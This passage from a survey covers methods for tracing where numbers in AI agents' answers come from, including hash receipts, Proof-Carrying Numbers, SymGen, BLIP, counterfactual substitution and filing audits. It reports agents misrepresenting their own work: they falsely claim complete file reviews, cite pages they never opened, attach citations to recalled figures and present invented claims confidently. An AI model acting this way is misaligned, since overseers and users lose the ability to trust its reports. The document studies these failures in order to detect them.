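A genuine receipt can end up beside the wrong claim. For example, an agent filling in the populations of two towns at once might attach each receipt to the other town's figure, and both receipts would still have valid signatures. To prevent this, *Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) computes one hash from the claim, its position in the answer, the source passage, the version of the source and the ordered log of the agent's steps. If any of these is replaced, the hash no longer matches.

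In tests, the method detected 1,275 of 1,280 swaps between claims, sources and runs. The benefit was clearest when a claim was moved from one answer to another. A system that stored the citation and the log separately detected 18% of these swaps, or 23% when both carried the same run number, while the joint hash detected 99%. Keeping good citations and good logs side by side in a shared record is therefore not enough to detect most of these swaps.

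Maxwell's program also controls what an agent can save to memory. It accepts entries from five of seven possible origins, including verified tool output and confirmation by a user. It rejects the other two, which are text the model wrote without a tool and untrusted text from the web. In a test, it blocked all 100 unauthorised entries, of which 50 were labelled as model-written and 50 had forged signatures. An agent that recalled 48,210 would have to leave the cell blank or ask an employee to confirm the number. But if the employee approves the number without looking it up, it enters the record as "user confirmed".

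### DataGemma: two values side by side

Google's DataGemma is an early attempt to show readers a retrieved value next to a recalled one. *Knowing When to Ask* (Radhakrishnan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes connecting the company's Gemma models to Data Commons, a collection of public statistics from census bureaus, the United Nations and other bodies.

Researchers trained language models on about 400 answers to write a short question next to each statistic, such as "What is the population of this town?" Software then identifies the place and the variable in the question, turns them into a database query and sends it to Data Commons. The reader sees the model's number alongside the returned number and its source. If the model wrote 48,210 and Data Commons returned 51,900, the reader would know which number came from the database without relying on the model to label it.

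The researchers tried this with 101 questions, most of which asked for statistics. With a smaller model, the value from Data Commons was correct in about 58% of cases, the model's own value was correct in 5%, and both were wrong in 33%. With a larger model, the corresponding figures were about 59%, 17% and 27%.

Most of the errors arose when Data Commons returned a statistic related to the model's query instead of the one requested, often because it lacked the right one. In about 7% of cases the model's query was wrong. The label "Data Commons" would be accurate in all of these cases, but the number would still mislead a reader who took it as the answer.

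Many queries also returned nothing. The paper reports that 23–24% got an answer, but its counts suggest a higher share. With the smaller model, 793 queries returned 366 values (46%), and with the larger, 407 queries returned 114 (28%). Coverage was much better for the United States than for other countries, where data below the national level was scarce. A town outside the United States might therefore have had only the recalled value.

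Google has since made Data Commons available to other models. *Introducing the Data Commons Model Context Protocol (MCP) Server* (Shah, 2025) describes a server that agents can query through MCP, a common standard for connecting models to tools. The global organisation ONE uses it for a data agent, according to Google (2025). Agents at first needed a local installation of the server, but *Access public data insights faster* (Moscoe, 2026) describes a version that runs on Google's cloud. Developers can now get the data more easily, but they have to decide whether to log the query or show the returned value beside the model's own figure.

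### Proof-Carrying Numbers: checking 48,210 before display

In DataGemma, readers had to compare the two numbers themselves. In *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, Solatorio (2025) has the software that displays the answer compare them instead. Solatorio works at the World Bank, which publishes development statistics for most countries.

For the town, the process would start with a query to the statistics office's server. The server returns a structured record with an identifier, say c81f, and fields for the indicator (total population), the entity (the town), the year, the value (48,210) and the unit (people). The model writes its sentence and puts the number in a tag that contains c81f. Before the sentence appears on screen, a program looks up c81f and compares the number in the tag with the value in the record, under a policy that the developer or the data provider has chosen.

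| What the model writes | Policy | What the reader sees |
|---|---|---|
| 48,210 with tag c81f | Exact match | Verified |
| 48,000 with tag c81f | Exact match | Warning |
| 48,000 with tag c81f | Match after rounding to thousands | Verified |
| "about 48,000" with tag c81f | Within 1%, if a word such as "about" is present | Verified |
| 51,900 with tag c81f | Exact match | Warning |
| 48,210 without a tag | Any | No mark |
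| €2,000 per head, computed and without a tag | Any | No mark |

The choice of policy matters a lot because a strict one can flag correct figures. In Solatorio's demonstration, the World Bank's data gave the Philippines' economic growth in 2024 as 5.69201612823412%. The model wrote 5.69%, and the program added a warning because the policy required an exact match. Too many such warnings would make a correct answer look unreliable.

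A loose policy can verify wrong figures. Solatorio's rounding rule rounds both the model's number and the official value before comparing them. If the policy rounded to the nearest ten thousand, it would verify 51,900 as the population of a town of 48,210, since both round to 50,000. A safer rule would round only the official value and require the model to write exactly that rounded number.

The display program computes the mark itself, so the model can't get one by typing a tick or the word "verified". Solatorio also proves that a number gets the mark only if it matches a record under the policy. These guarantees hold whether or not the model is honest, but the system's usefulness depends on the model adding tags, because the program checks only tagged numbers. Solatorio reports that models added tags reasonably often in early experiments but gives no rate. If a model omitted the tags from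 half of its retrieved values, those values would look the same as recalled ones.

As with a supporting citation, the mark doesn't show where the model got the number, so a recalled 48,210 with the tag c81f would pass too. A more serious problem is that the program doesn't read the sentence, so the district's population would pass in a sentence about the town if the tag pointed to the district's record.

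The World Bank has released software for the method under the name *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*. A post on the Bank's Data Blog tells users to treat any number without a mark as unverified, and the project page recommends the same default for settings that face audits. In a shared record, the mark would have to travel with the number as a link to c81f, because no program would repeat the check if someone copied only a tick into a spreadsheet.

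### SymGen: pointers instead of digits

Proof-Carrying Numbers lets the model write the digits and then checks them. *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes SymGen, a method that doesn't need this check. The model receives a table and writes the name of a field in double curly brackets wherever a value belongs. For the town, it would write "The town has", then a pointer to the population field, then "residents". Software replaces the pointer with 48,210 and keeps a link to the cell, so the model cannot mistype the number or substitute one from memory.

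The model could still point to the wrong cell, but recording the link while writing is much more reliable than guessing it later. Three of the researchers checked the pointers in summaries of 20 basketball games, and more than 99% were right with both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A program that searched the table for each number after the model had written ordinary text found the right field only 35% and 46% of the time, respectively. This is because the same number often appears in several cells, such as when a player has 12 points and 12 rebounds.

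Some pointers failed because they referred to a field that didn't exist. In the worst of the data-to-text tests, 4% of the texts had at least one such gap, which the software filled with the word "undefined". That would look bad in a report, but it's safer than a wrong population figure that looks plausible. In a user study, people took about 20% less time to check a text when it had links to the source cells.

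SymGen can also handle computed values. The model could write a formula that divides the budget field by the population field, and the software would do the division and keep the links to both fields. On maths problems with large numbers, GPT-4 solved 75% with this method, 64% when it wrote out its reasoning as usual, and 79.5% when it wrote a complete program. The formula can still be wrong, but the reader can see it.

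Later systems give the model even less freedom. In *Provenance Before Prose* (2026), software chooses which statistical results go into a report, supplies their numbers and decides how strongly the text may state them. The model writes only short connecting paragraphs. This prevents more errors than SymGen, where the model chooses the cells, but it suits reports with a fixed structure better than open questions.

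Other systems let the model write digits and reject any number that isn't on an approved list. *FinVeriQA* (2026) answers questions about companies and discards any draft containing a number that its code did not compute, but it doesn't check that the number belongs to the company the question is about. *One Reflection Is Not Enough* (2026) describes an automated research system that checks each number in a results table against its measured values, with a tolerance of 1%.

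A list of approved numbers gives weaker protection as it grows. For example, a list might hold the populations of 300 towns, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 5,000 and 500,000. If the software accepts any number within 1% of any entry, an invented number in that range has a roughly 70% chance of passing. Checking it against one particular cell, as Proof-Carrying Numbers does, reduces that chance to less than 1%.

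### Finding the source after the answer

All of these methods require changes to how an agent works, and they can't help with answers that already exist. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran, 2026) presents BLIP, a method that works with any model after it has produced an answer. One of its intended uses is a journalism project on police records, in which reporters have to check answers that a model took from more than 3,500 case files.

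BLIP looks for a small part of the document from which the same model gives the same answer. If an agent read the whole council PDF and reported 48,210, the procedure would be:

1. Divide the PDF into 20 blocks and rank them by how relevant they seem to the question and the answer.
2. Give the model the top block and ask the question again. If the answer changes, add the next block, and so on. After about eight blocks, switch to a binary search, which is cheaper when the evidence is spread out.
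3. Remove sentences from the remaining text, singly or in growing batches, as long as the model still answers 48,210.
4. Repeat the third step until removing any single sentence would change the answer.

The result might be one sentence from page 14. In tests on research papers, encyclopedia articles, contracts and medical texts, the remaining passages were about 3% to 11% of the original length. Finding them cost 1.1 to 1.4 times as much as answering the original question and took 4 to 10 seconds.

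Lin and colleagues also asked the models which sentences they had used. These sentences were enough to reproduce the answer in only 37–79% of cases, depending on the model and the documents. BLIP scored 100% because it never keeps a passage that fails this test. Two sets of questions about tables allow a fairer comparison, because the researchers knew the correct rows. BLIP found exactly those rows for 96–100% of the questions, and the models named them for 58–83%.

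A passage that reproduces an answer can still be the wrong evidence. Lin and colleagues give the example of a question about the year a paper came out, for which BLIP may return an entry in the paper's reference list that happens to have the same year. BLIP can also return too little of the evidence for an average. If a document lists the numbers 1 to 5 and the question asks for their average, the number 3 alone may be enough to reproduce the answer, although all five went into it. A planner who used BLIP to trace the average population of several towns could likewise get back only the figure for one town of average size.

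As with the permissive rule, the model's memory can interfere, because the model may answer 48,210 when given an irrelevant paragraph or no text at all. An empty result would be a useful warning that the model could answer without the document, but it wouldn't prove that the model ignored page 14 the first time. BLIP reconstructs what would have been enough to produce the answer and, unlike a receipt, doesn't record what the software did.

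### Errors the software cannot detect

If a source is wrong, the software will correctly label where a false number came from. Neither Basu's nor Maxwell's system is meant to protect against tools that return false data. Checking several sources helps only if they are independent, so Maxwell's program groups web pages that repeat the same article to try to ensure this. It recognised every copy with about 15% of the words changed, 40% of those with about 30% changed, and none after heavier rewriting. Three websites that heavily reword one mistaken report about the town would therefore count as three sources.

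Paraphrase also makes claims hard to match to a record. An agent might write that the town "has nearly doubled in size" or is "too small for a hospital", which leaves no digits to compare with the receipt. Hu and colleagues' simplest check for support accepts a claim if at least half of its words appear in the source passage. It accepted all 16 claims that the researchers had designed to fool it, all with valid receipts. A stricter check, which also looked for contradictions, accepted 7% of unsupported claims in a larger test and 9% when the errors were of a new kind.

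It's also difficult to stop an agent from presenting an inference as something it observed. Basu's software relies partly on the model to label its inferences as inferences. Radhakrishnan and colleagues found that the problem can be common when they tried a second design, in which a model read whole tables from Data Commons before answering. About 99% of the numbers it quoted were accurate, but 28% of its conclusions from them were wrong or unsupported with one version and 24% with the other. For example, the model took a median age of 35 as evidence of a large population of young professionals and families. If the planners' table had a column for "demand for clinics", a conclusion like this could look as well sourced as a properly retrieved population figure beside it.

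Some figures never pass through a tool that the software controls. These include recalled values, numbers that an employee types in and, as Maxwell points out, anything an agent fetches through a route that bypasses the logging program. They all lack a receipt, so the software can't tell which were recalled. Basu's partial remedy for agents whose tool calls the system can't log is to fetch the web pages they cite, repeat their calculations and look for the same facts in independent sources. This adds 200 to 500 milliseconds per answer. These checks can confirm that page 14 contains 48,210, but not that the agent opened the page.

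## Experiments on whether models can say where a figure came from

When a figure has no receipt, the only evidence readers have of its origin may be the model's own label, such as "retrieved" or a citation to page 14. Models usually supply a label when asked, but it may be wrong. To test these labels, researchers need cases where they know the figure's origin for certain. The changed-document test that Abbas and colleagues used provides such cases.

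### Changing the date in the passage

The test applied a method called counterfactual substitution to factual questions from ASQA, a public test set. For each question, a search program supplied five Wikipedia passages and the model wrote an answer with citations. Software then searched for a number that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and reran the question.

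One example is the question of when Apple made the first iPhone. The passages and the first answer both give 2007, so the software changes every 2007 in the passages to 1967. An answer of 1967 must then come from the passages, and an answer of 2007 from memory. The table shows this question and three others put to Qwen2.5 models.

| Subject | True year | Year in the edited passages | Year in the new answer | Verdict |
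|---|---|---|---|---|
| First iPhone | 2007 | 1967 | 1967 | Read |
| Founding of the Seljuk Empire | 1037 | 1866 | 1037 | Recalled |
| The film *Smokey and the Bandit* | 1977 | 1952 | 1977 | Recalled |
| Last season of *Jersey Shore* | 2012 | 2029 | 2029, with a note that the date may be an error | Read |

The 1967 date for the iPhone is obviously wrong, but its citation correctly identifies where the year came from. The model gets the Seljuk Empire's date right but cites passages that give the year as 1866.

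The researchers excluded questions that contain the number, since nobody can tell whether the model took it from the question. They also dropped the 19–24% of cases in which the new answer contained neither the true number nor the false one. If models recall more or less often in those cases than in the others, the measured rates are inaccurate.

### Recalled numbers with citations

The experiment covered five sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters (another word for weights), and Llama-3.1-8B.

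| Model | Recalled claims | Recalled claims with a citation | Read claims with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6 of 498 (1.2%) | 17% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27 of 417 (6.5%) | 44% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38 of 456 (8.3%) | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35 of 426 (8.2%) | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56 of 420 (13.3%) | 89% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70 of 446 (15.7%) | 94% | 98% |

Most of the numbers came from the passages. But the four models above 1.5 billion parameters attached citations to 89–100% of the claims they recalled, about as often as to claims from the passages. Readers therefore can learn almost nothing from these models' citations about whether a number was recalled.

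Larger Qwen models recalled figures more often, perhaps because they have memorised more. The trend comes mainly from the difference between the smallest and largest models. Model family also matters, as Llama-3.1-8B recalled figures almost twice as often as the Qwen model of similar size.

The rates also depend on how far the software moved the date. With a change of 2 to 5 years, Qwen2.5-7B recalled 4.6% of claims and Qwen2.5-14B recalled 8.5%. With the usual change of 18 to 40 years, the rates were 8.2% and 13.3%, and with 120 to 200 years they were 16.3% and 17.6%. Rejecting an 1866 date for the Seljuk Empire is arguably good judgement, so the test partly measures resistance to implausible evidence. The results for the smallest change are probably the best guide for the towns table, where an old population estimate and a new one may differ by only a few per cent.

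As with *Jersey Shore*, Qwen2.5-14B often gave the false date and objected to it. Abbas and colleagues counted these 140 answers, about a quarter of the model's records, as read. Without them, its recall rate would be 20.0% instead of 13.3%. Three annotators who judged 120 of the model's answers without seeing the labels tended to disagree with this choice. Their majority view matched the label in 83% of cases, and in 18 of the 20 mismatches they thought the model had recalled a value the software counted as read.

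An earlier version of the test had a more serious flaw. The software edited the text of the passages but not their titles, so a passage called "2016 Summer Olympics" could have a body that said 2029. A model that read 2016 in the title was then counted as having recalled it. The researchers noticed this when annotators disagreed with 18 of 97 labels, 15 of them because of the unedited titles. Fixing the flaw reduced the rate from 18.7% to 8.2% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 12.4% to 6.5% for Qwen2.5-1.5B and from 22.3% to 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B.

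Anyone who tries this on the council's PDF would have to change 48,210 in the tables, captions and headings as well as on page 14. The household figures would have to change too, because a model could multiply 19,284 by 2.5 to recover the old population. Thousands separators can also cause errors. The software sometimes read the "000" in "4,000" as the whole number, which hardly affected a test made up largely of years but could spoil one on populations.

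### Why checking the cited page doesn't help

The usual way to verify a citation is to have a program judge whether the passage supports the claim. Abbas and colleagues tested whether low support could identify recalled claims. They scored each method by how often it ranked a random recalled claim as more suspicious than a random one the model had read, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Four support-checking programs averaged 0.53 across the six models. Giving the programs only the cited passage, instead of the best of the five passages, didn't help.

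The researchers argue that this failure is unavoidable, because a model that answers from memory picks a passage that agrees with its answer. This applies to ordinary documents such as the council's PDF.

But the experiment doesn't demonstrate this, because the edited passages contradicted the recalled claims. None of the 35 recalled claims from Qwen2.5-7B cited a passage containing its number, whereas 96.5% of the cited claims that the model had read did. Comparing the digits would have separated the two groups almost perfectly. The support checker gave the recalled claims a higher average score, 0.33 against 0.21, so it was also bad at detecting that two numbers differ. A digit comparison is therefore worth running on the towns table, though it won't find a recalled number that matches the page.

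### What the model would have written without the page

A better clue is whether the model would have produced the number anyway. Suppose that, without the PDF, the model gives 48,210 a probability of 0.60 as the population of a well-known town and 0.001 as that of an obscure one. With the PDF in the prompt, both probabilities rise to 0.95. Software that checks only the final answer can't distinguish the two cases, but the probabilities without the PDF show that the model could probably have recalled the well-known town's population.

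Abbas and colleagues found that the probabilities a model gave with the passages present were no better than guessing at showing where a figure came from on five of the six models. The change in probability between having the passages and not having them scored 0.79 on average when measured at the exact position of the number. It scored only about 0.67–0.70 over the whole sentence, because most of the words in a sentence have nothing to do with the number. Removing passages to see which ones mattered scored about 0.59–0.67.

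In practice, software wouldn't be told which number in an answer to examine. When the researchers had it score every number and use the most suspicious one, the result for Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.76 to 0.67.

A more serious problem is that the label is supposed to record where the model got a figure, and this signal only shows whether the model already knew it. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the number without any passages for 220 claims. In the substitution test, it gave the remembered number for only 29 of them and followed the edited passages for the other 191. Software that flagged every figure the model knew as recalled would be wrong about most of these claims. In the towns table, it would flag the populations of famous cities even if the agent had copied every one from the census.

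### When a warning is worth giving

Even an imperfect detector might be useful if mistakes are cheap. Suppose that software flags some figures as recalled, and that missing a recalled figure costs *c* times as much as flagging a sound one. If a share *p* of the flags is correct (the precision), each flag saves *p* × *c* on average and costs 1 − *p*. Flagging therefore pays only if

*p* > 1 / (1 + *c*).

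If spoiling a true label is as bad as leaving a false one, acting on the flags helps only when more than half of them are correct. The best precision that Abbas and colleagues achieved on any model was 45%. At that rate, acting on 100 flags would correct 45 false labels and spoil 55 true ones, leaving the table with ten more wrong labels than before. The researchers conclude that their detector isn't accurate enough to use.

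That conclusion depends on how much worse a miss is than a false flag. At 45% precision, flagging breaks even when a miss is about 1.2 times as bad as a false flag. If a miss is three times as bad, and a false flag counts as one unit of harm, the same 100 flags prevent 135 units and cause 55. However, the 45% came from Qwen2.5-14B, where recalled claims were common, so a flag was more likely to be correct. With misses counted as three times as bad, the detector reduced the total harm from errors by 32% for that model, by 7% and 3% for two others, and not at all for the remaining three.

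For the health authority, a flag could mean "look this up". A false flag would waste a few minutes, whereas an unchecked population figure could lead planners to put a clinic in the wrong town. Because the difference in harm is so large, planners may not need a detector and could check every entry instead. If 8% of the entries are recalled, this is equivalent to flagging them all with a precision of 8%, and it becomes worthwhile once a miss does 11.5 times as much harm as an unnecessary check. The detector would be more useful to a team that can't check everything and needs to decide where to start.

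### Moving a citation with a few words

Counterfactual substitution tests whether the number depends on the passages, and Wallat and colleagues tested whether the citation does too. They used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model trained to answer from documents and cite them. They copied a few words, such as "Emperor penguin", from a claim in one of its answers into a document that didn't support that claim, then asked the same question again. If the model now cited the altered document for the claim, they took this as a sign that it was choosing citations by matching words.

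The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when the document was random, 57% when the model had considered it relevant but not cited it, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else. These percentages exclude the answers in which the original statement didn't reappear, about a third of the total.

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B and added a control without the planted words. In one example, the model correctly said that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. When the researchers added four words from that answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary instead, although the article on Ledger was still there.

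With relevant but uncited passages, citations moved in 9–15% of cases on three sets of questions about Wikipedia articles and in 3% on a set based on other web pages. The control was most useful for passages that the model had already cited for another claim. The researchers had chosen these passages because they all had a citation somewhere in the answer without the planting, so the fact that 79–90% had one after it doesn't show that the planting had an effect. Counting only citations attached to the right claim gave 11–20%. Wallat and colleagues also aimed to count only those citations, but they had no such control, so some of their 55% may have another cause. The two sets of results are hard to compare because the models and counting rules differed.

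Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other teams had built from the same model by rewarding it for correct final answers. The agents' citations were no more reliable than the original model's, and one agent did slightly worse on the web pages. The test could have missed differences of less than about seven percentage points, and the agents had to use fixed passages instead of searching for their own. Still, it's not surprising that the training didn't help, because the reward never depended on the citation.

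These tests show that a citation is weak evidence of origin, but they don't show that the model recalled the answer. The model may have read Ledger's name in the right article and then cited the wrong one. Khan and Bhuyan also mention a more charitable reading, that a model citing the altered passage may be following the instruction to cite the passages, since the planted words do appear there. They didn't check how many cases fit this reading.

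van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside Llama-3.1-8B for the reason. They asked it for the capital of Uganda twice, once with the sentence "Kampala is the capital of Uganda" and once with an unrelated one. The instructions told it to cite the document only if it had used it. The researchers then copied internal values from one run into the other to see which of them changed the model's tendency to add a citation.

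An early step, in which the model matches a name in the document with the same name in the question, was important to whether it gave a citation. Changing the internal values at the word "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or remove the citation, even though the text of the question was the same in both runs. The values at the answer, "Kampala", were not among the most decisive. The researchers conclude that the decision to cite can run alongside the process that produces the answer and needn't depend on it.

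If a similar mechanism applies to numbers, an agent may cite the council's PDF because the town's name appears in it, regardless of where the 48,210 came from. That would fit the high citation rates for recalled claims. But the study covers one fairly small model and mainly single-sentence documents, and it didn't trace how the model produces the answer, so the two processes may overlap more than they appear to.

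### Asking the model directly

An agent could also be asked whether it read the number or remembered it. *Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, using well-known facts such as capitals and chemical symbols. Each model saw a one-sentence document, answered a question, and then said whether the answer came from the document or its own knowledge. When asked for the capital of France, the models usually named the document as their source if it said the capital was Paris or Tokyo, and their own knowledge if it was about Canada or the weather. Their answers and reports were as expected in 92–100% of runs for nearly every model and type of document.

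This result is better than those for models that had to pick out the right documents from a larger set, but the task was much easier. The source is clear if a model answers "Tokyo", which it must have read, or if it is given a sentence about snow and answers "Paris" from memory. But if the document says "Paris" and the model already knows that, the expected report is "document", and nobody can tell whether that report is right. Most entries in the towns table would be of this kind, because documents and memory often agree.

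The researchers then studied how the models produce these reports. As a model reads and writes, it stores intermediate results for each piece of text and uses them to generate later words. Changing the stored results for the document after the model had answered never altered the report. The report changed every time the researchers replaced the stored results for the question and answer with those from another run, in which the question and answer were worded identically but the document was different. The model therefore bases its report on information stored when it answered, rather than looking back at the document.

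That is somewhat encouraging for self-labelling, because the model could base its labels on more than a guess. The trace also seems somewhat connected to the choice of source. When Afendulev and colleagues altered the same internal values while the two smaller models were answering, 51–85% of the answers switched between the document's value and the remembered one. However, they couldn't establish whether the trace indicates that the model used the document or only that a relevant document was available.

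The trace may also fade, or become harder to use, as a task goes on. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) tested six open models on pairs of words. The user supplied both words in some pairs, and the model made up the second word in others. When asked straight away where the second word had come from, the models recognised every word of their own. When asked after a block of pairs, they were right about only 48% of their own words and 66% of the user's, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

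Without feedback on their answers, the models did even worse on their own words. They were right about 38% of them and attributed the rest to the user. This is the more dangerous mistake for a shared record because it resembles labelling a recalled population figure as retrieved. Making up a word differs from recalling a fact, and newer models may do better, but it would still be sensible to have an agent label each figure when entering it rather than after finishing the table.

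### What frontier agents say they read

The closest evidence on leading commercial models concerns whole files instead of single figures. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review sets of files, such as the code of a billing service, and to report how they had done it. The researchers then compared these reports with logs of what the models had opened. They used a lenient standard, counting a file as covered if the model had seen a single line that appeared in no other file.

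The agents left out at least one file in 68% of the runs. In 80% of those incomplete reviews, the report either falsely claimed to cover everything or didn't mention the gap. The table gives the results for five of the models and for all twelve combined.

| Model | Incomplete reviews | Falsely claimed to be complete | Didn't mention the gap | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 74% | 2% | 25% |
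| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 of 100 | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 of 100 | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 of 40 | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| All twelve models | 774 of 1,140 | 53% | 28% | 20% |

All the files fitted into the models' prompts and nobody told the agents to hide anything, so neither prompt length nor instructions explain the missing files. The agents that made false claims also missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had covered every file.

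These results make it hard to assume that a model reports its sources truthfully just because it is stronger. An agent that claims to have read a council report it never opened could also cite a specific page of that report, although it may be more careful about a specific citation than about a general statement that it read everything.

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a similar case. An agent listed sustainability ratings for Volkswagen, including 23.6 from one agency and 72 from another, and cited a page on the company's website as the primary source. The log shows that the agent never opened that page. It had tried two other addresses on the site 25 times without success. The numbers may have come from search results or from the model's memory, but the log wasn't enough to tell which.

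Models sometimes give a better account of where their claims came from when someone challenges them. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) documents a session in which Claude Fable 5 mixed accurate figures from result files with three invented claims about a study's design, all in the same confident tone. After the author pointed out inconsistencies, the model listed what it had made up. This is one person's experience, and the author's objections helped the model, so the session doesn't show that the model could have labelled the claims correctly when it wrote them.

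### Reading the origin from internal activity

Even if a model's statements are unreliable, its internal activity might indicate where a number came from. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) compared the internal states of nine open models when run with and without a passage. Some of the Wikipedia passages were old enough to be in the models' training data, and others were too recent. The comparison distinguished the older passages from the recent ones with scores of 0.71 to 0.95, on the same scale where 0.5 is guessing. Methods that judged only how likely the model found the text scored at most 0.60.

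This is strong evidence about whether the model had probably seen the passage before, and so might have recalled its contents. Yu and colleagues say explicitly that it doesn't establish which source the model used for any particular answer. They have much more information about the model than the probability tests use, but, as with those tests, they can't tell whether the model used what it knew.

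Other methods work on individual pieces of text, which suits numbers better. *CORTEX* (Furumai, Haruta and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the retrieved documents change the model's internal state at each piece of the answer. *TPA* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) divides the probability of each piece among seven sources, including the retrieved text and the part of the network that researchers associate with stored knowledge. *InterpDetect* (2025) scores retrieved text and stored knowledge separately, and found that signals from a very small model could help to check the output of larger ones. All three are designed to find hallucinations, meaning statements that the documents don't support, so their success doesn't show how well they would identify a population figure that the model recalled but that happens to match the PDF.

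Researchers can often predict from a model's internal activity whether it will follow a document or its memory, and can change the outcome by altering that activity. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) points out that neither ability proves that the model normally uses that activity to choose. A detector based on it could therefore work well in an experiment and fail on ordinary documents, where the model may rely on something else.

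These methods need access to a model's internal values, which companies don't usually give to customers. Counterfactual substitution needs only a document that someone can edit and an agent they can run again. The health authority could change the populations in copies of 50 council reports, ask its agent to fill in the table from them, and count how many of the original numbers it entered. If it entered four, the estimated recall rate would be 8%, with a plausible range of about 3% to 19%. This would help planners judge how far to trust the agent's citations in general, but it wouldn't tell them which entries in the real table were recalled.

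## Audits that trace reported figures to their sources

A correctly copied and truthfully labelled figure can still mislead planners if it describes the district rather than the town. Editing the source and asking the agent again wouldn't reveal this mistake, because the agent did read the number there. An auditor has to open the source and check that the number refers to the same thing the agent used it for. Researchers have done this for company filings and for scientific papers written by AI agents. In both cases, most of the faulty numbers were real numbers that described something else.

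### One firm's shares reported as a group's

Zhu and colleagues wrote 540 questions about US company filings and froze a set of 2,163 documents so that later amendments couldn't change the correct answers. Of the questions, 120 are about financial statements, 200 about deferred compensation (pay that executives receive later), and 220 about Form 13F, on which large investment managers list the shares they hold.

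Their benchmark, NumTrace, gives each number in an agent's answer a record with five fields. This is the record for GPT-6 Astra's answer about the Point72 group's shares in Take-Two:

| Field | Entry for "256 shares" |
|---|---|
| Source | One row of one firm's Form 13F |
| Stated binding | Take-Two shares held by the Point72 group at the end of 2022 |
| Binding of the number in the source | Take-Two shares held by one firm in the group on that date |
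| Derivation | Copied, with no calculation |
| Step where the error first appears | Extraction, when the model picked the row |

The answer passes the value check but fails the binding check, because the row covers only one of the three firms that hold the group's 2,854,645 shares. It also fails the support check, because the row is not evidence for a claim about the whole group. A label citing that row would still have correctly identified the figure's source.

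Such mistakes are easy to make with Form 13F because a number's meaning depends largely on rules that don't appear beside it. Managers reported values in thousands of dollars until 3 January 2023 and in dollars from then on. Some amendments replace earlier rows and others add to them. A firm's row counts towards a group total only if the filings link that row to the group. Population tables can have the same problem, for instance when a footnote several pages away defines the boundary of a "town".

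### Correct digits, wrong binding

The researchers tested three agents, which could search the documents but not the web. Each agent wrote up to six queries, received five passages per query, quoted the lines it needed, chose any formulas and wrote a short report.

| | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers scored | 1,454 | 1,347 | 1,568 |
| Passed the value check | 99.0% | 98.8% | 95.2% |
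| Passed the binding check | 93.8% | 94.7% | 84.6% |
| Passed the support check | 92.4% | 93.2% | 78.1% |
| Passed the binding check, group totals only | 48.5% | 41.9% | 43.0% |

The agents rarely miscopied a number, but more than half of their group totals failed the binding check. When a question asked about one firm's position on the same form, 88–100% of their numbers passed. Of the 172 binding errors on group totals with correct digits, half repeated one firm's own holding. For example, Claude gave Jennison Associates' 23,240,649 Broadcom shares as the Prudential group's total, which was actually 28,526,203.

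The group results are uncertain because they rest on only nine groups. Claude's 48.5% has a plausible range of 29% to 68%. In 24 of the 60 group questions, only one firm's shares counted that quarter, so its holding was the correct answer. The agents may therefore have done even worse on questions that required adding several firms' holdings.

Poor search results explain some of the errors. In a separate test with standard queries, the search found all the necessary passages for 57% of the questions, but for only 10% of those about a manager's three largest positions. But an agent that finds only one firm's row can still write that the total is incomplete. An agent can do the same for a hospital group's bed count if it finds only one of the group's three hospitals.

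The table isn't a fair ranking of the agents. Claude and GPT each declined about 17–18% of the items, while DeepSeek declined only 3%. The software also couldn't score 37% of Claude's numbers, compared with 4% of GPT's and 21% of DeepSeek's. Because the filings are public, some of the numbers that passed may be recalled values with matching citations.

### How the scoring rules affect the share

Zhu and colleagues use "right number, wrong account" for a number that passes the value check but fails the binding check. These errors make up 90 of Claude's 110 failing claims (82%), 71 of GPT's 92 (77%) and 233 of DeepSeek's 345 (68%). There were few failures of other kinds because the agents copied digits so reliably.

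Two scoring rules also raise the share. First, the value check ignores scale. Claude read an entry of $542 as thousands and reported "$0.54 million". This passed the value check and counted as a binding error in the unit, though many readers would call it a wrong number.

The second rule concerns computed values. If an agent copies its inputs and does the arithmetic correctly, but the result differs from the reference answer, the scorer records a binding error on the grounds that the agent must have used the wrong inputs or formula. An example would be dividing the town's budget by the district's population. Without these cases, the shares fall to 72%, 62% and 54%. Binding errors still account for most failures, but only narrowly for DeepSeek.

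Checking answers against an answer key would have caught most of these errors but not explained them. It would have missed 37 in which the wrongly bound number happened to equal the right answer. In one case, the question asked about a 50% limit in Apple's pay disclosures for fiscal 2022, and the agent took the figure from the 2024 document. The limit was the same in both years, so the answer was correct, but the same mistake would give a wrong answer for any company that had changed its limit.

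### Errors by the scorer

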